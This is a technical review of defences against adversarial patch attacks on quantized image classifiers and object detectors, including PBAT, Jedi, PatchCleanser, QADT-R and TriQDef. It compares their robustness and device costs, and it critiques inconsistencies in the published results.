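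Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, adapted the idea to object detectors. A photograph may contain many objects, and trying several positions for each would take too long. PBCAT therefore places one patch at random inside each object's bounding box, divides the patch into smaller squares, and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also changes every pixel of the image by up to 4/255, which is meant to help against printed clothing that covers much more of a person than a patch does. Doubling the patch size instead made the detector much less robust, perhaps because the patches hid too much of each object.

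PBCAT computes the gradients for both the weights and the attack in one backward pass, so training takes about as much computation as usual. Against one type of adversarial clothing, a detector trained with PBCAT had an average precision of 60.2%, 29.7 points above the best earlier defence. Like PBAT, PBCAT adds no computation at run time.

### PBAT on 8-bit networks

Guesmi and colleagues tested PBAT against LAVAN patches on a 32-bit network and on 8-bit networks made with quantization-aware training (QAT) and post-training quantization (PTQ). Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) without PBAT, then with it.

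| Patch | 32-bit | QAT | PTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8, seen in training | 88.17 / 40.39 | 81.56 / 40.56 | 85.24 / 45.44 |
| 10 by 10, seen in training | 92.33 / 57.86 | 84.33 / 56.77 | 87.48 / 60.60 |
| 8 by 8, made at 4 bits | 89.92 / 62.10 | 83.40 / 71.42 | 86.78 / 75.16 |
| 10 by 10, made at 2 bits | 91.18 / 65.30 | 85.62 / 78.34 | 87.91 / 81.09 |

PBAT still works well after quantization if the patches resemble those used in training. For 8 by 8 patches, the ASR is almost the same after QAT as at 32 bits, and 5 points higher after PTQ. But for patches made at 4 bits, which were not used in training, the ASR rises to 71.42% after QAT and 75.16% after PTQ. This is mainly because PBAT is less effective against 4-bit patches. After QAT, it lowers their ASR by 12 points, compared with 41 points for patches like those used in training. Without PBAT, the 4-bit patches succeed only about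 2 points more often than the others.

The 32-bit PBAT network also does much worse against the 4-bit patches, with an ASR of 62.10% instead of 40.39%. About 22 of the 31 points that the QAT network loses are therefore lost without any rounding in the defended network, so quantization shift, which Guesmi and colleagues blame, can't be the main cause. PBAT seems to defend poorly against new patches in general, and rounding makes this somewhat worse. A test with newly made 32-bit patches would show whether the patch's bit-width matters.

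The version of PBAT tested in *TriQDef* may also be weaker than the original. *TriQDef* reports that PBAT takes 1.52 times as long to train as ordinary QAT, but 25 attack steps per batch should take far longer. Training on a stored collection of patches would explain the short time, and a network could learn to recognise those patches. The timings may also be wrong, since the same table lists Double-Win Quantization (DWQ) at 1.05 times, although that method attacks every batch with seven steps of PGD.

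With PBAT, the ASR at 2 bits on CIFAR-10 was 39.7% for familiar patches and 65.3% for unseen ones, compared with 73.08% for an undefended ResNet-56. On ImageNet, the ASR for unseen patches was 64.6% with PBAT, but only 52.25% for an undefended 2-bit ResNet-34. PBAT probably didn't make the network easier to fool, because the two ImageNet tests used different patches, as with the odd DWQ results.

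### Removing the patch from the image

Instead of changing the network, a defender can look for the patch and paint over it. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, find it by its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixels in a small window are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with brightness $i$. A window of uniform colour has an entropy of 0 bits, and one in which all 256 levels are equally common has 8. In their samples, the mean entropy of adversarial patches was at least 30% higher than that of natural images. The defence, called Jedi, has four steps:

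1. Slide a window across the image and record the entropy at each position.
2. Keep only the positions above a threshold, which depends on the entropy of typical clean images and of the current one.
3. Pass the result through an autoencoder, a small network that Tarchoun and colleagues trained to complete the outline of a patch from fragments.
4. Fill in the outlined area with colours from its surroundings (inpainting).

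A Google adversarial patch (GAP) reduced the accuracy of a 32-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 74.10% to 39.26%, and the Jedi defence raised it to 64.34%. *PAD* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, objects that setting Jedi's threshold requires prior knowledge of both clean images and patches.

An attacker who knows about Jedi could try a low-entropy patch. Tarchoun and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing colours from a patch during optimisation, and the patch's success rate fell from 64% to 8%. They conclude that effective patches may need high entropy. The test was fairly mild, since the attack removed colours by trial and error and did not target the autoencoder or the inpainting. They also report that Jedi handles patches that look like natural objects well, yet on one outdoor dataset it correctly located only 38.8% of them, while an older defence that looks for sharp changes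 in brightness located 73.11%. Li, Zhu and colleagues say that cleaning defences, including Jedi, can fail against strong adaptive attacks.

PatchBlock, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested on Jetson boards, also looks for unusual regions. It cuts the image into windows of 50 pixels, measures how strongly each window's pixel values depend on those of its neighbours, and picks out the most unusual 1%. It then discards 10% to 15% of the information in those windows. On a Jetson Orin Nano, the GAP attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.55% to 3.05%, and PatchBlock restored it to 66.0%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they tested only standard patches.

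DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) processes the whole image without locating the patch. It adds random noise, then uses a diffusion model, a large network trained to remove noise step by step, to produce a clean version. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, hides a pixel-level change of 0.03, but a patch that changes whole blocks of pixels by 0.9 remains visible, and the diffusion model may restore it along with the rest of the scene.

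### Masking and interval bounds

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, cover parts of the image in turn, without trying to find the patch. Their masks are large enough, and close enough together, for at least one of them to hide the whole patch wherever it is. The procedure works like this:

1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
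2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority, and classify the image again with every mask added as a second one.
3. If all these two-mask labels agree with the first mask's label, output it.
4. If no minority label passes, output the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes the network classify a picture of a dog as a cat. Most masks miss the patch, so the network still predicts "cat". When a mask hides the patch, the network predicts "dog", and adding a second mask doesn't change the prediction, so the defence accepts "dog". If the network predicts "fox" under some other mask, one of the second masks will hide the patch and change the prediction to "dog", so the defence rejects "fox".

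PatchCleanser guarantees that if the network classifies an image correctly under all pairs of masks, no patch up to the assumed size can change the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. On ImageNet, it had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image.

With $n$ masks, a clean image normally takes $n$ forward passes, and each mask that disagrees with the majority adds up to $n$ more. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the minimum width of a mask as $p + s - 1$ for a patch of width $p$ and a distance $s$ between masks. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image, this gives:

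| Masks | Width of each mask | Share of image hidden | Passes if all agree | Passes if one disagrees | Most passes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 128 pixels | 33% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 by 3 | 96 pixels | 18% | 9 | 18 | 81 |
| 6 by 6 | 64 pixels | 8% | 36 | 72 | 1,296 |

Using fewer masks saves time, but each one hides more of the object. Tarchoun and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy under attack was 56.97% (only 4.87% certified) with 2 by 2 masks and 64.00% with 6 by 6 masks. The larger set matched Jedi's accuracy but took about ten times as long.

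Chiang and colleagues train with the same kind of interval bounds as Lechner and colleagues, but let the pixels under the patch take any value. The device runs the trained network once per image, as usual. Training takes much more computation, because a 5 by 5 patch has 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image and each has its own bounds. Xiang and colleagues say that this computation restricts the method to small networks and low-resolution images. Rao and colleagues consider its guarantees too weak for many practical uses, even against patches of 2 by 2 or 5 by 5 pixels. Still, the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) notes that the method's certified accuracy exceeded the accuracy of two earlier cleaning defences under actual attack.

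Quantization should be less of a problem for masking than for interval bounds. PatchCleanser's proof uses only the network's output labels, so it also holds for an integer network if the developer checks the masked images on that network. With interval bounds, the developer would have to redo the calculation in integer arithmetic, as Lechner and colleagues did. No one appears to have published a test of a certified patch defence on a quantized network. A 2-bit network may well be worse at recognising partly hidden objects, which would lower PatchCleanser's certified accuracy without invalidating the proof.

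### A doubtful comparison on ImageNet

The only published comparison of these defences at low precision seems to be the one in *TriQDef*. It gives the following robust accuracies for ResNet-50 on ImageNet under LAVAN:

| Defence | 32-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| PBAT | 53.4% | 37.1% |
| PBCAT | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| DiffPure | 41.7% | 19.6% |
| Jedi | 64.3% | 23.4% |

In the table, Jedi is the best of the four at 32 bits but loses almost two-thirds of its accuracy at 2 bits, while the training methods lose less than a third. This comparison may be misleading for several reasons.

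The PBAT figures are the clearest problem. Another table in the same paper lists 53.4% and 37.1% as PBAT's attack success rates under LAVAN on ImageNet. Both tables can't be right unless two different experiments happened to give the same numbers. If the figures are success rates, PBAT's robust accuracy is at most 46.6% at 32 bits and 62.9% at 2 bits, so it rises at low precision instead of falling. It's also unclear whether the PBCAT figures are accuracies. Li, Zhu and colleagues built PBCAT for object detectors, and Guesmi and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to a classifier.

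Jedi's 64.3% matches the 64.34% that Tarchoun and colleagues published for ResNet-50, but they tested it against GAP rather than LAVAN. Guesmi and colleagues may have copied the number. *PatchBlock*, whose authors include all three from *TriQDef*, lists two other defences at 35.02% and 30.96%, exactly as Tarchoun and colleagues do. Reusing published results is normal, but here it would mean that Jedi was tested against one attack at 32 bits and another at 2 bits. The GAP patch was also fairly weak, since an undefended network still had 39.26% accuracy against it.

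The 2-bit results for Jedi and DiffPure are lower than one would expect without a defence. LAVAN had an ASR of 52.25% on an undefended 2-bit ResNet-34, which leaves an accuracy of about 35% or 48%, depending on which errors the ASR counts. However, Jedi and DiffPure were tested on ResNet-50, possibly with patches made at 2 bits, which would be stronger. The table has no row for an undefended ResNet-50, so it can't show whether cleaning the image helped or did harm.

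Jedi calculates entropy from the input image and never uses the classifier's features, so the classifier's bit-width has no effect on whether Jedi finds the patch. This contradicts Guesmi and colleagues' explanation of the drop, which is that Jedi relies on intermediate features that low precision makes too coarse.

Rounding the image itself to 2 bits before running Jedi would leave it unable to find anything unless it was recalibrated. A window with only four brightness levels has an entropy of at most 2 bits, and the fixed thresholds that Tarchoun and colleagues tried were all between 5 and about 6.1. Running Jedi on the original 8-bit image would avoid this problem. Another possible cause is that a 2-bit network is less accurate when part of the image has been painted over.

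### What could run beside an integer network

Jedi, PatchBlock and DiffPure need only the image, so a developer could add any of them to a quantized network without retraining it. PatchCleanser doesn't need retraining either, but it runs the network many times. The times below are per ImageNet image, and those for PatchCleanser are calculated from the 0.072 seconds that Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured for one pass of ResNet-50 on a Jetson Orin Nano.

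| Defence | Added time | Added memory |
|---|---|---|
| PBAT, PBCAT, interval bounds | None | None |
| PatchBlock | 0.32 s | Not reported |
| Jedi | 12–25 ms or 1.13 s | 0.5–1 GB |
| PatchCleanser, 2 by 2 | 0.2–0.5 s | Little |
| PatchCleanser, 6 by 6 | 2.5–5.1 s | Little |
| DiffPure | 5.58–17.14 s | Over 7 GB |

The two times for Jedi come from papers that share authors. *TriQDef* gives 12 to 25 milliseconds, in unexplained square brackets, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues give 1.133 seconds. Different hardware could account for much of the gap. The longer time appears to come from the Orin Nano, because the PatchBlock time beside it matches the one for that board. The longer time is also the more useful figure for an edge device.

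Using Jedi only to detect attacks would add computation. In the version *SpaNN* (2025) describes, the network classifies the image before and after cleaning, and the system reports an attack if the labels differ.

PatchBlock runs on the board's CPU while the GPU runs the network, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues say preserves throughput. However, cleaning an image takes more than four times as long as classifying it, so the board would process about three images a second instead of 14. The researchers process two to four images at a time to keep both processors busy, but this helps only if the CPU can clean several images in the time it needs for one.

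A developer could quantize Jedi's autoencoder like any other small network, although Guesmi and colleagues argue that it needs floating-point arithmetic, which integer-only devices lack. These devices could also calculate entropy using pixel counts and a stored table of logarithms. The inpainting would be harder to convert. A device could instead fill the area with the average colour of its border, but this would probably reduce accuracy.

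Memory is the bigger obstacle on a microcontroller. Jedi's autoencoder has one input and one output for every pixel, with 100 neurons in between. For the 96 by 96 images of the person detection task, that makes about 1.8 million weights. At 8 bits each, they would leave hardly any of an STM32F4's 2 megabytes of flash for the classifier. Reducing the entropy map to 24 by 24 would cut the autoencoder to about 115,000 weights, though the smaller map would outline the patch less precisely.

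Very small images cause a different problem. A 6 by 6 patch on a CIFAR-10 image has only 36 pixels, so its entropy can't exceed 5.2 bits, which is close to the entropy of an ordinary textured surface.

PatchCleanser would fit on a microcontroller because it needs no second network and the device can apply the masks one at a time, but speed would limit its use. The boards that Huckelberry and colleagues tested took roughly 0.04 to 0.25 seconds per CIFAR-10 query, including the time to send the image. With 36 masks, a clean image would take 1.3 to 9 seconds. That might be acceptable for a doorbell that checks one picture per visitor, but not for a drone.

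## Training on patches at several bit-widths: QADT and QADT-R

After quantization, patch-based adversarial training (PBAT) still protects a network against patches like those it was trained on, but it does much worse against new ones. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique attribute this to quantization shift and propose two training methods that account for bit-width: Quantization-Aware Defense Training (QADT) and a randomized successor, QADT-R. Both change only the training, so the finished network needs no extra memory or time on the device.

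### QADT as written

In the first version of their study, from November 2024, Guesmi and colleagues mention QADT only as future work. They suggest including patches that exploit low precision in quantization-aware training (QAT). They also suggest varying the size, position and rotation of the patches, training at random bit-widths, and suppressing unusually strong activations. The algorithm and its results first appear in a later revision.

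In the revised study, Guesmi and colleagues give the following procedure:

1. Start from random weights.
2. For each batch, generate patches "for quantization levels $Q$", varying their size, position, rotation and intensity.
3. Apply simulated quantization to the patches.
4. Paste them into the images, keeping the clean versions too.
5. Run the model $M$ on both versions and add the two losses: $L = \text{Loss}(M(x), y) + \text{Loss}(M(x_{\text{adv}}), y)$.
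6. Update the weights.
7. After the last epoch, quantize the model for the device.

During training, the QADT algorithm rounds only the patch. The model stays at 32 bits until the last step, so its weights never adapt to rounding. Despite its name, the method is therefore PBAT with more varied patches, followed by post-training quantization (PTQ), rather than quantization-aware training. The code may differ from the printed algorithm, since Guesmi and colleagues say that QADT lets models "adapt to altered gradients", which would require a quantized model somewhere in the training loop. They may have used quantized copies to generate the patches in step 2, but they don't describe the generator.

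Rounding a patch's colours is a poor substitute for rounding the network. At 8 bits it changes nothing, because image pixels already have 256 levels. At 2 bits, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.82, 0.41 and 0.10 becomes 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the patch has at most 64 colours. An attacker has no reason to use so few, since low-precision networks usually keep 8-bit inputs. Step 3 may still help by adding variety to the patches.

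### One table of results for QADT

The published evidence for QADT is a single test, with 10 by 10 pixel LAVAN patches on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20. These are the attack success rates (ASR):

| Training | 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.29% | 57.51% |
| Adversarial, PGD with 7 steps | 44.01% | 39.69% |
| QADT | 21.3% | 10.65% |

QADT looks very effective, but the 57.51% for the undefended 8-bit network is doubtful, because smaller patches succeeded far more often against it. If the 8-bit test used weaker patches, QADT's 10.65% is too low as well. The 10.65% is also exactly half of the 32-bit figure, which may be a coincidence.

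Guesmi and colleagues report no clean accuracy for QADT and no results below 8 bits, where quantization shift should matter most. The table also leaves out PBAT, the method that QADT most resembles. Comparing the two would have shown whether rounding the patches helps.

In the middle row, training on pixel-level PGD images halved the ASR at 32 bits, although the group's 2025 paper describes such training as failing against patches. In it, Guesmi and colleagues report an ASR of about 57% for PBAT against familiar patches of the same size. If the tests were comparable, ordinary adversarial training would do better than training on patches, which is implausible. They may not be comparable, because the 2025 paper doesn't name the network in its PBAT test. Another possible explanation is that the patches used against the PGD-trained network came from an undefended one, since PGD training makes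 a network resist transferred attacks well.

### The three parts of QADT-R

QADT-R, from March 2025, does quantize the network during training. Guesmi and colleagues divide it into three parts.

Adaptive Quantization-Aware Patch Generation makes the patches. At bit-width $b$, with quantizer $Q_b$, image $x$, patch $p$ and mask $M$, the training image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = Q_b(x)(1 - M) + Q_b(p)\,M$$

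Guesmi and colleagues say that this part quantizes only the patch and preserves the rest of the image, but the equation rounds both. They also say that the patches come from quantized models, which is the important difference from QADT. An attack on the $b$-bit network can find patches that work despite its rounding, which rounding the colours of a finished patch cannot do. However, they give no formula for optimising $p$, and their list of settings omits the patch size, step size and number of attack steps.

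Dynamic Bit-Width Training draws new bit-widths for the weights and activations at every training step:

$$(b_w, b_a) \sim \text{Uniform}(B), \qquad B = \{32, 8, 5, 4, 2\}$$

All bit-widths share the same stored weights, as in Double-Win Quantization (DWQ), but the finished network runs at one fixed precision, so an integer-only chip could run the 8-bit version. The notation is unclear about whether weights and activations use the same randomly drawn bit-width at each training step. If they do, one step in five trains a 2-bit network. If their bit-widths are drawn separately, only one step in 25 does, and most steps train mixtures such as 2-bit weights with 32-bit activations.

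The printed settings don't match this procedure. At 20 epochs per bit-width, the five bit-widths would take 100 epochs, but the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 50. A fixed number of epochs per bit-width also doesn't fit a procedure that draws a new bit-width at each step. DWQ keeps separate batch normalization layers for each precision, but Guesmi and colleagues don't say whether QADT-R does.

Gradient-Inconsistent Regularization changes the gradient before the weight update. If $\nabla L_b$ is the gradient of the loss at bit-width $b$, training uses

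$$\tilde{\nabla} L_b = \nabla L_b + \alpha R, \qquad R = \beta \frac{\nabla L_b}{\lVert \nabla L_b \rVert} + \epsilon + \gamma \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$, $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. The term with $\beta$ points in the same direction as the original gradient, so it makes the step longer without misaligning anything. The constant $\epsilon$ is supposed to prevent numerical instability, but for that it would have to be in the denominator, where it would stop a division by zero. Only the random noise $\xi$ makes the gradient noticeably inconsistent, and Guesmi and colleagues give no value for $\gamma$, which sets its strength. According to the text, the perturbation applies to lower-bit models; according to the settings, it applies to half of all training steps.

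### One training step by hand

A toy network classifies an image of three greyscale pixels by computing their weighted sum $z$, where a positive $z$ means the correct class. The pixels are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.45, the stored weights are 0.45, 0.30 and −0.40, and the patch covers the third pixel. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$. For simplicity, we use only the loss on the patched image and set $\gamma$ to 1.

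1. The draw gives 2 bits for both weights and activations. Pixels can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and we let weights be −1, −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The image rounds to (2/3, 0, 1/3) and the weights to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Without a patch, the score is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, which is correct.
2. The patch starts at 0.60, which rounds to 2/3 and gives a score of 0. The third weight is negative, so the straight-through estimator (STE) tells the attack to make the patch brighter. A step of 0.30 takes it to 0.90, which rounds to 1.
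3. The patched image is now (2/3, 0, 1). Its score is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so the network is wrong.
4. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, again through the STE, is (−0.36, 0, −0.54).
5. The term with $\beta$ lengthens this to (−0.42, 0, −0.62). The noise typically changes each number by about 0.005, giving for example (−0.41, −0.01, −0.62).
6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored weights become 0.49, 0.30 and −0.34.

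On the same patched image, the update raises the 8-bit version's score from about −0.06 to 0.02, so it now classifies the image correctly. The 2-bit version is still wrong because its weights round to the same values as before, and they won't change until the third stored weight rises above −0.25. Training at only 8 bits could stop changing the weights once the 8-bit network was right by a comfortable margin, but training at random bit-widths keeps returning to the 2-bit network and correcting for its errors.

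The noise hardly matters in this example, but it adds up over the weights in a real network. With a million weights and $\gamma = 1$, the noise vector would have a length of about 5, which could easily exceed the gradient's. Without knowing $\gamma$, we cannot tell whether the method adds a slight disturbance or mostly noise.

### Can training noise stop an attacker?

Guesmi and colleagues argue that patch attacks need a consistent gradient over many steps, so random gradients make it harder to optimise a patch. This confuses the gradients used in training with those available to the attacker. Someone who has the finished network, with fixed weights $w^*$, computes

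$$\nabla_p L\big(f_b(x(1 - M) + p\,M;\ w^*),\ y\big)$$

The noise $\xi$ doesn't appear in this expression. It affected the weights during training, but the finished network always gives the same output for the same image. The attacker's gradients therefore contain only the usual STE error, and the attacker doesn't need to average them over many noise draws, which would be necessary against a defence that adds noise at run time.

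The noise could help indirectly by leading training to different weights. Those weights might be more robust, for instance because they rely less on any small group of pixels. They might instead only cause gradient masking, in which case a better attack would remove the gain. If the noise also affects the gradients used to generate the training patches, it could weaken those patches and make the training less useful.

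The explanation is even less relevant to an attack that transfers patches from another network, because the attacker never computes gradients on the defended network. Guesmi and colleagues don't say which kind of attack they used to test QADT-R.

### Results on familiar and unseen patches

These are the ASR figures for LAVAN patches. "Unseen" patches differ from the training patches in structure, scale and quantization settings.

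| Dataset | Defence | Patches | 32-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PBAT | Seen | 51.4% | 46.7% | 45.8% | 43.2% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | QADT-R | Seen | 28.5% | 24.2% | 22.8% | 20.5% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PBAT | Unseen | 77.2% | 73.7% | 71.4% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | QADT-R | Unseen | 30.1% | 26.7% | 24.9% | 22.3% | 21.0% |
| ImageNet | PBAT | Seen | 51.4% | 47.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% | 37.1% |
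| ImageNet | QADT-R | Seen | 33.1% | 28.4% | 25.7% | 23.5% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet | PBAT | Unseen | 78.5% | 73.7% | 70.1% | 67.2% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | QADT-R | Unseen | 35.4% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 25.6% | 23.7% |

QADT-R works almost as well on unseen patches as on familiar ones. At 2 bits on CIFAR-10, its ASR rises by 1.7 points on unseen patches, while PBAT's rises by 25.6. QADT-R's ASR is 15 to 23 points lower than PBAT's on familiar patches and 41 to 47 points lower on unseen ones. For familiar patches, Guesmi and colleagues claim a reduction of over 25% compared with PBAT and DWQ, but this holds only for DWQ.

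But the unseen patches may have been less new to QADT-R than to PBAT. In a separate test of PBAT, Guesmi and colleagues used patches made at 4 and 2 bits as the unseen ones, and QADT-R trains on patches made at both bit-widths. If the main test used the same kind of patches, QADT-R had already trained on patches at those bit-widths, while PBAT had not. Guesmi and colleagues also don't say whether the two defences trained on the same range of patch sizes and positions. A fair baseline would be PBAT with equally varied patches, or DWQ with patches in place of its pixel-level attacks.

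They also describe QADT-R as robust at unseen bit-widths, but they tested it only at the five used in training, when they could easily have tested it at 3 or 6 bits too.

All the reported QADT-R results are for LAVAN patches, although the same paper also tests GAP and DPR patches on undefended networks. The strength of the attack is a bigger concern, because a stronger attack nearly doubled a patch-trained network's error in tests by Rao and colleagues. A convincing test of QADT-R would optimise patches against the defended network at the device's own bit-width, with many restarts.

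### Clean accuracy and correct answers under attack

Guesmi and colleagues report these clean accuracies:

| Dataset | Training | 32-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary QAT | 89.4% | 87.8% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | PBAT | 88.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | QADT-R | 87.9% | 84.3% | 81.2% | 77.2% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary QAT | 85.2% | 82.8% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
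| ImageNet | PBAT | 84.1% | 80.9% | 78.2% | 75.4% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet | QADT-R | 84.5% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 75.9% | 72.3% |

The paper's claims that QADT-R lowers clean accuracy by less than 2% and does slightly better than PBAT are true on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, QADT-R loses 3.1 to 3.9 points at 8 bits and below, and it does slightly worse than PBAT at every precision. The lost accuracy is still a small sacrifice if the robustness is real.

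The CIFAR-10 tables call the network ResNet-54, which isn't in the paper's list of architectures. It is almost certainly ResNet-56, since *TriQDef* gives the same clean accuracies for ResNet-56 with ordinary QAT. Guesmi and colleagues don't say which images they used to train the ImageNet networks, so it isn't clear whether the 1,000 test images were among them.

The clean accuracies also help show which errors count towards the ASR. At 2 bits on CIFAR-10, the QADT-R network misclassifies 24.9% of images without any patch, yet its ASR is only 19.3%. On ImageNet, the figures are 27.7% and 21.8%. If every error counted, the ASR could be lower than the clean error rate only if the patches corrected more mistakes than they caused. The ASR must therefore cover only images that the network classified correctly without a patch. If the group used the same definition for undefended networks, 2-bit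 precision reduced LAVAN's effect on ResNet-34 by roughly half, rather than almost two-thirds.

With this definition, robust accuracy is approximately clean accuracy × (1 − ASR). On CIFAR-10 with familiar patches, QADT-R's robust accuracy is therefore about 62.8% at 32 bits, 63.9% at 8 bits and 60.6% at 2 bits. The ASR falls by 9 points between 32 and 2 bits, but robust accuracy doesn't rise, because the 2-bit network makes more mistakes on clean images. On unseen patches at 2 bits, robust accuracy is about 59.3% for QADT-R and 26.2% for PBAT.

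### Which part matters most?

Guesmi and colleagues removed each part of QADT-R in turn. The CIFAR-10 results include these ASR figures, with the main results added for comparison:

| Version | Seen, 32-bit | Seen, 2-bit | Unseen, 32-bit | Unseen, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without patch generation | 34.5% | 39.5% | 38.2% | 45.9% |
| Without random bit-widths | 30.2% | 36.1% | 34.5% | 42.3% |
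| Without gradient noise | 27.6% | 33.2% | 31.8% | 38.8% |
| Full method, ablation | 24.8% | 31.3% | 26.4% | 33.9% |
| Full method, main results | 28.5% | 19.3% | 30.1% | 21.0% |

Removing patch generation raises the ASR the most, by 8 to 13 points across both datasets. Removing random bit-widths raises it by 5 to 8 points, and removing gradient noise raises it by 2 to 6. This order is the same at every bit-width, for seen and unseen patches.

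For seen patches, however, Guesmi and colleagues write that robustness drops most when they remove the gradient noise. For unseen patches, they correctly say that it drops most when they remove the patch generation. They also overstate the effect of the gradient noise on unseen patches, saying that removing it raises the ASR at 8 bits by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on ImageNet, when their tables give 5.2 and 4.8. Without repeated training runs, some of the smaller differences could be chance. One would also expect a modest effect if the noise only changes the weights slightly and doesn't obstruct the attacker.

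The benefit of random bit-widths needs a different explanation from the one Guesmi and colleagues offer, which is that a network trained at a fixed bit-width overfits to it. Such a network should do well at its own bit-width and badly at the others, but without random bit-widths, the ASR for unseen patches on CIFAR-10 is 8.0 to 8.4 points higher at all five bit-widths. Perhaps they trained a separate network for each bit-width. If so, random rounding would help by making the training more varied, much as moving the patch around does, and even a developer who only uses 8 bits would benefit.

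### Two results for the same method

The last two rows of the ablation table should match, because both describe the full method under LAVAN on CIFAR-10. But as the bit-width drops from 32 to 2, the ASR falls from 28.5% to 19.3% in the main results and rises from 24.8% to 31.3% in the ablation. On ImageNet, it falls from 33.1% to 21.8% in the main results and rises from 28.5% to 35.0% in the ablation. Stronger patches in one of the tests can't explain this, since they should raise the ASR at every bit-width.

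Lower precision makes the defence more effective according to the main results, but less effective according to the ablation, in which the 2-bit network is the most exposed. The conclusion a developer should draw depends on which result is right.

The PBAT results have the same problem. In the separate PBAT test, unseen patches succeeded more often against the 8-bit QAT network than against the 32-bit one, and Guesmi and colleagues cite this as evidence that quantization shift breaks PBAT. But in the main results, PBAT's ASR on unseen patches falls steadily as bit-width decreases. If the main results are right, quantization shift was not the problem QADT-R needed to solve.

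One explanation is that some columns are reversed. *TriQDef*, the group's 2026 paper on a different defence, contains four of the same numbers in the opposite order. For QADT-R without gradient noise, on ImageNet with unseen patches, the ablation lists 35.6%, 37.5%, 39.2%, 40.8% and 42.6% from 32 bits down to 2. For its own defence with one part removed, *TriQDef* lists 42.6%, 40.8%, 37.5% and 35.6% at 32, 5, 4 and 2 bits. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one of these tables probably contains results from the wrong experiment.

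The results for an undefended AlexNet are reversed too. In the first version of the 2024 study, Guesmi and colleagues reported that the ASR rose from 79.20% at 32 bits to 89.01% at 2 bits. In *TriQDef*, it falls from 89.01% at 32 bits to 79.20% at 2 bits.

Reversing the columns of the QADT-R ablation would make its trend match the main results, but the full method's ASR would still be 2 to 7 points higher in the ablation. Something else must also differ, such as the patches or the trained networks.

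Using the worse figure for QADT-R in each case shrinks its lead over PBAT at 2 bits with familiar patches to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 points on ImageNet, which is too small to mean much on 1,000 images. With unseen patches, QADT-R is still far ahead, at 33.9% against PBAT's 65.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% against 64.6% on ImageNet. QADT-R's advantage on unseen patches therefore holds whichever table is right, but it depends on whether those patches were equally new to both defences.

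## Making bit-widths disagree: TriQDef

TriQDef, the third defence from Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, also trains one set of weights on patched images at several bit-widths. It adds two penalties that make the network's versions at different bit-widths less alike, so that a patch made at one precision should fail at another. The group released it in August 2025, and Guesmi and colleagues published a revised version at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. As with QADT-R, the finished network runs at one fixed precision and needs no extra time or memory on the device.

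### What the precisions have in common

For TriQDef, Guesmi and colleagues compared the input gradients of networks at different bit-widths in three ways:

| Measure | 32 and 5 | 32 and 4 | 32 and 2 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Edge overlap | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| HOG similarity | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

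Cosine similarity compares two gradients number by number. The other two measures treat each gradient as a picture and compare the patterns in it.

For edge overlap, the Sobel operator calculates how sharply the values change around each pixel, and the pixels with the sharpest changes count as edges. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that are edges in both pictures divided by the number that are edges in at least one.

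HOG stands for histogram of oriented gradients, where "gradients" means changes of brightness within a picture. The method divides the picture into cells of 4 by 4 pixels, adds up the edge strength in each direction within each cell, and evens out the contrast over blocks of 2 by 2 cells. The HOG similarity is the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists of totals.

Guesmi and colleagues conclude that patches transfer because the gradients share edges and textures even when they point in different directions. But they don't say what score two unrelated gradients would get. HOG totals can't be negative, so their cosine similarity is well above zero even for random pictures. If each of a cell's 16 pixels has an equally strong edge in one of nine random directions, the expected similarity between two such pictures is 16/(16 + 8), or about 0.67. Unrelated gradients may therefore get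 much of the 0.81 too, which would also explain why that score hardly changes while the gradients' own cosine similarity varies fivefold.

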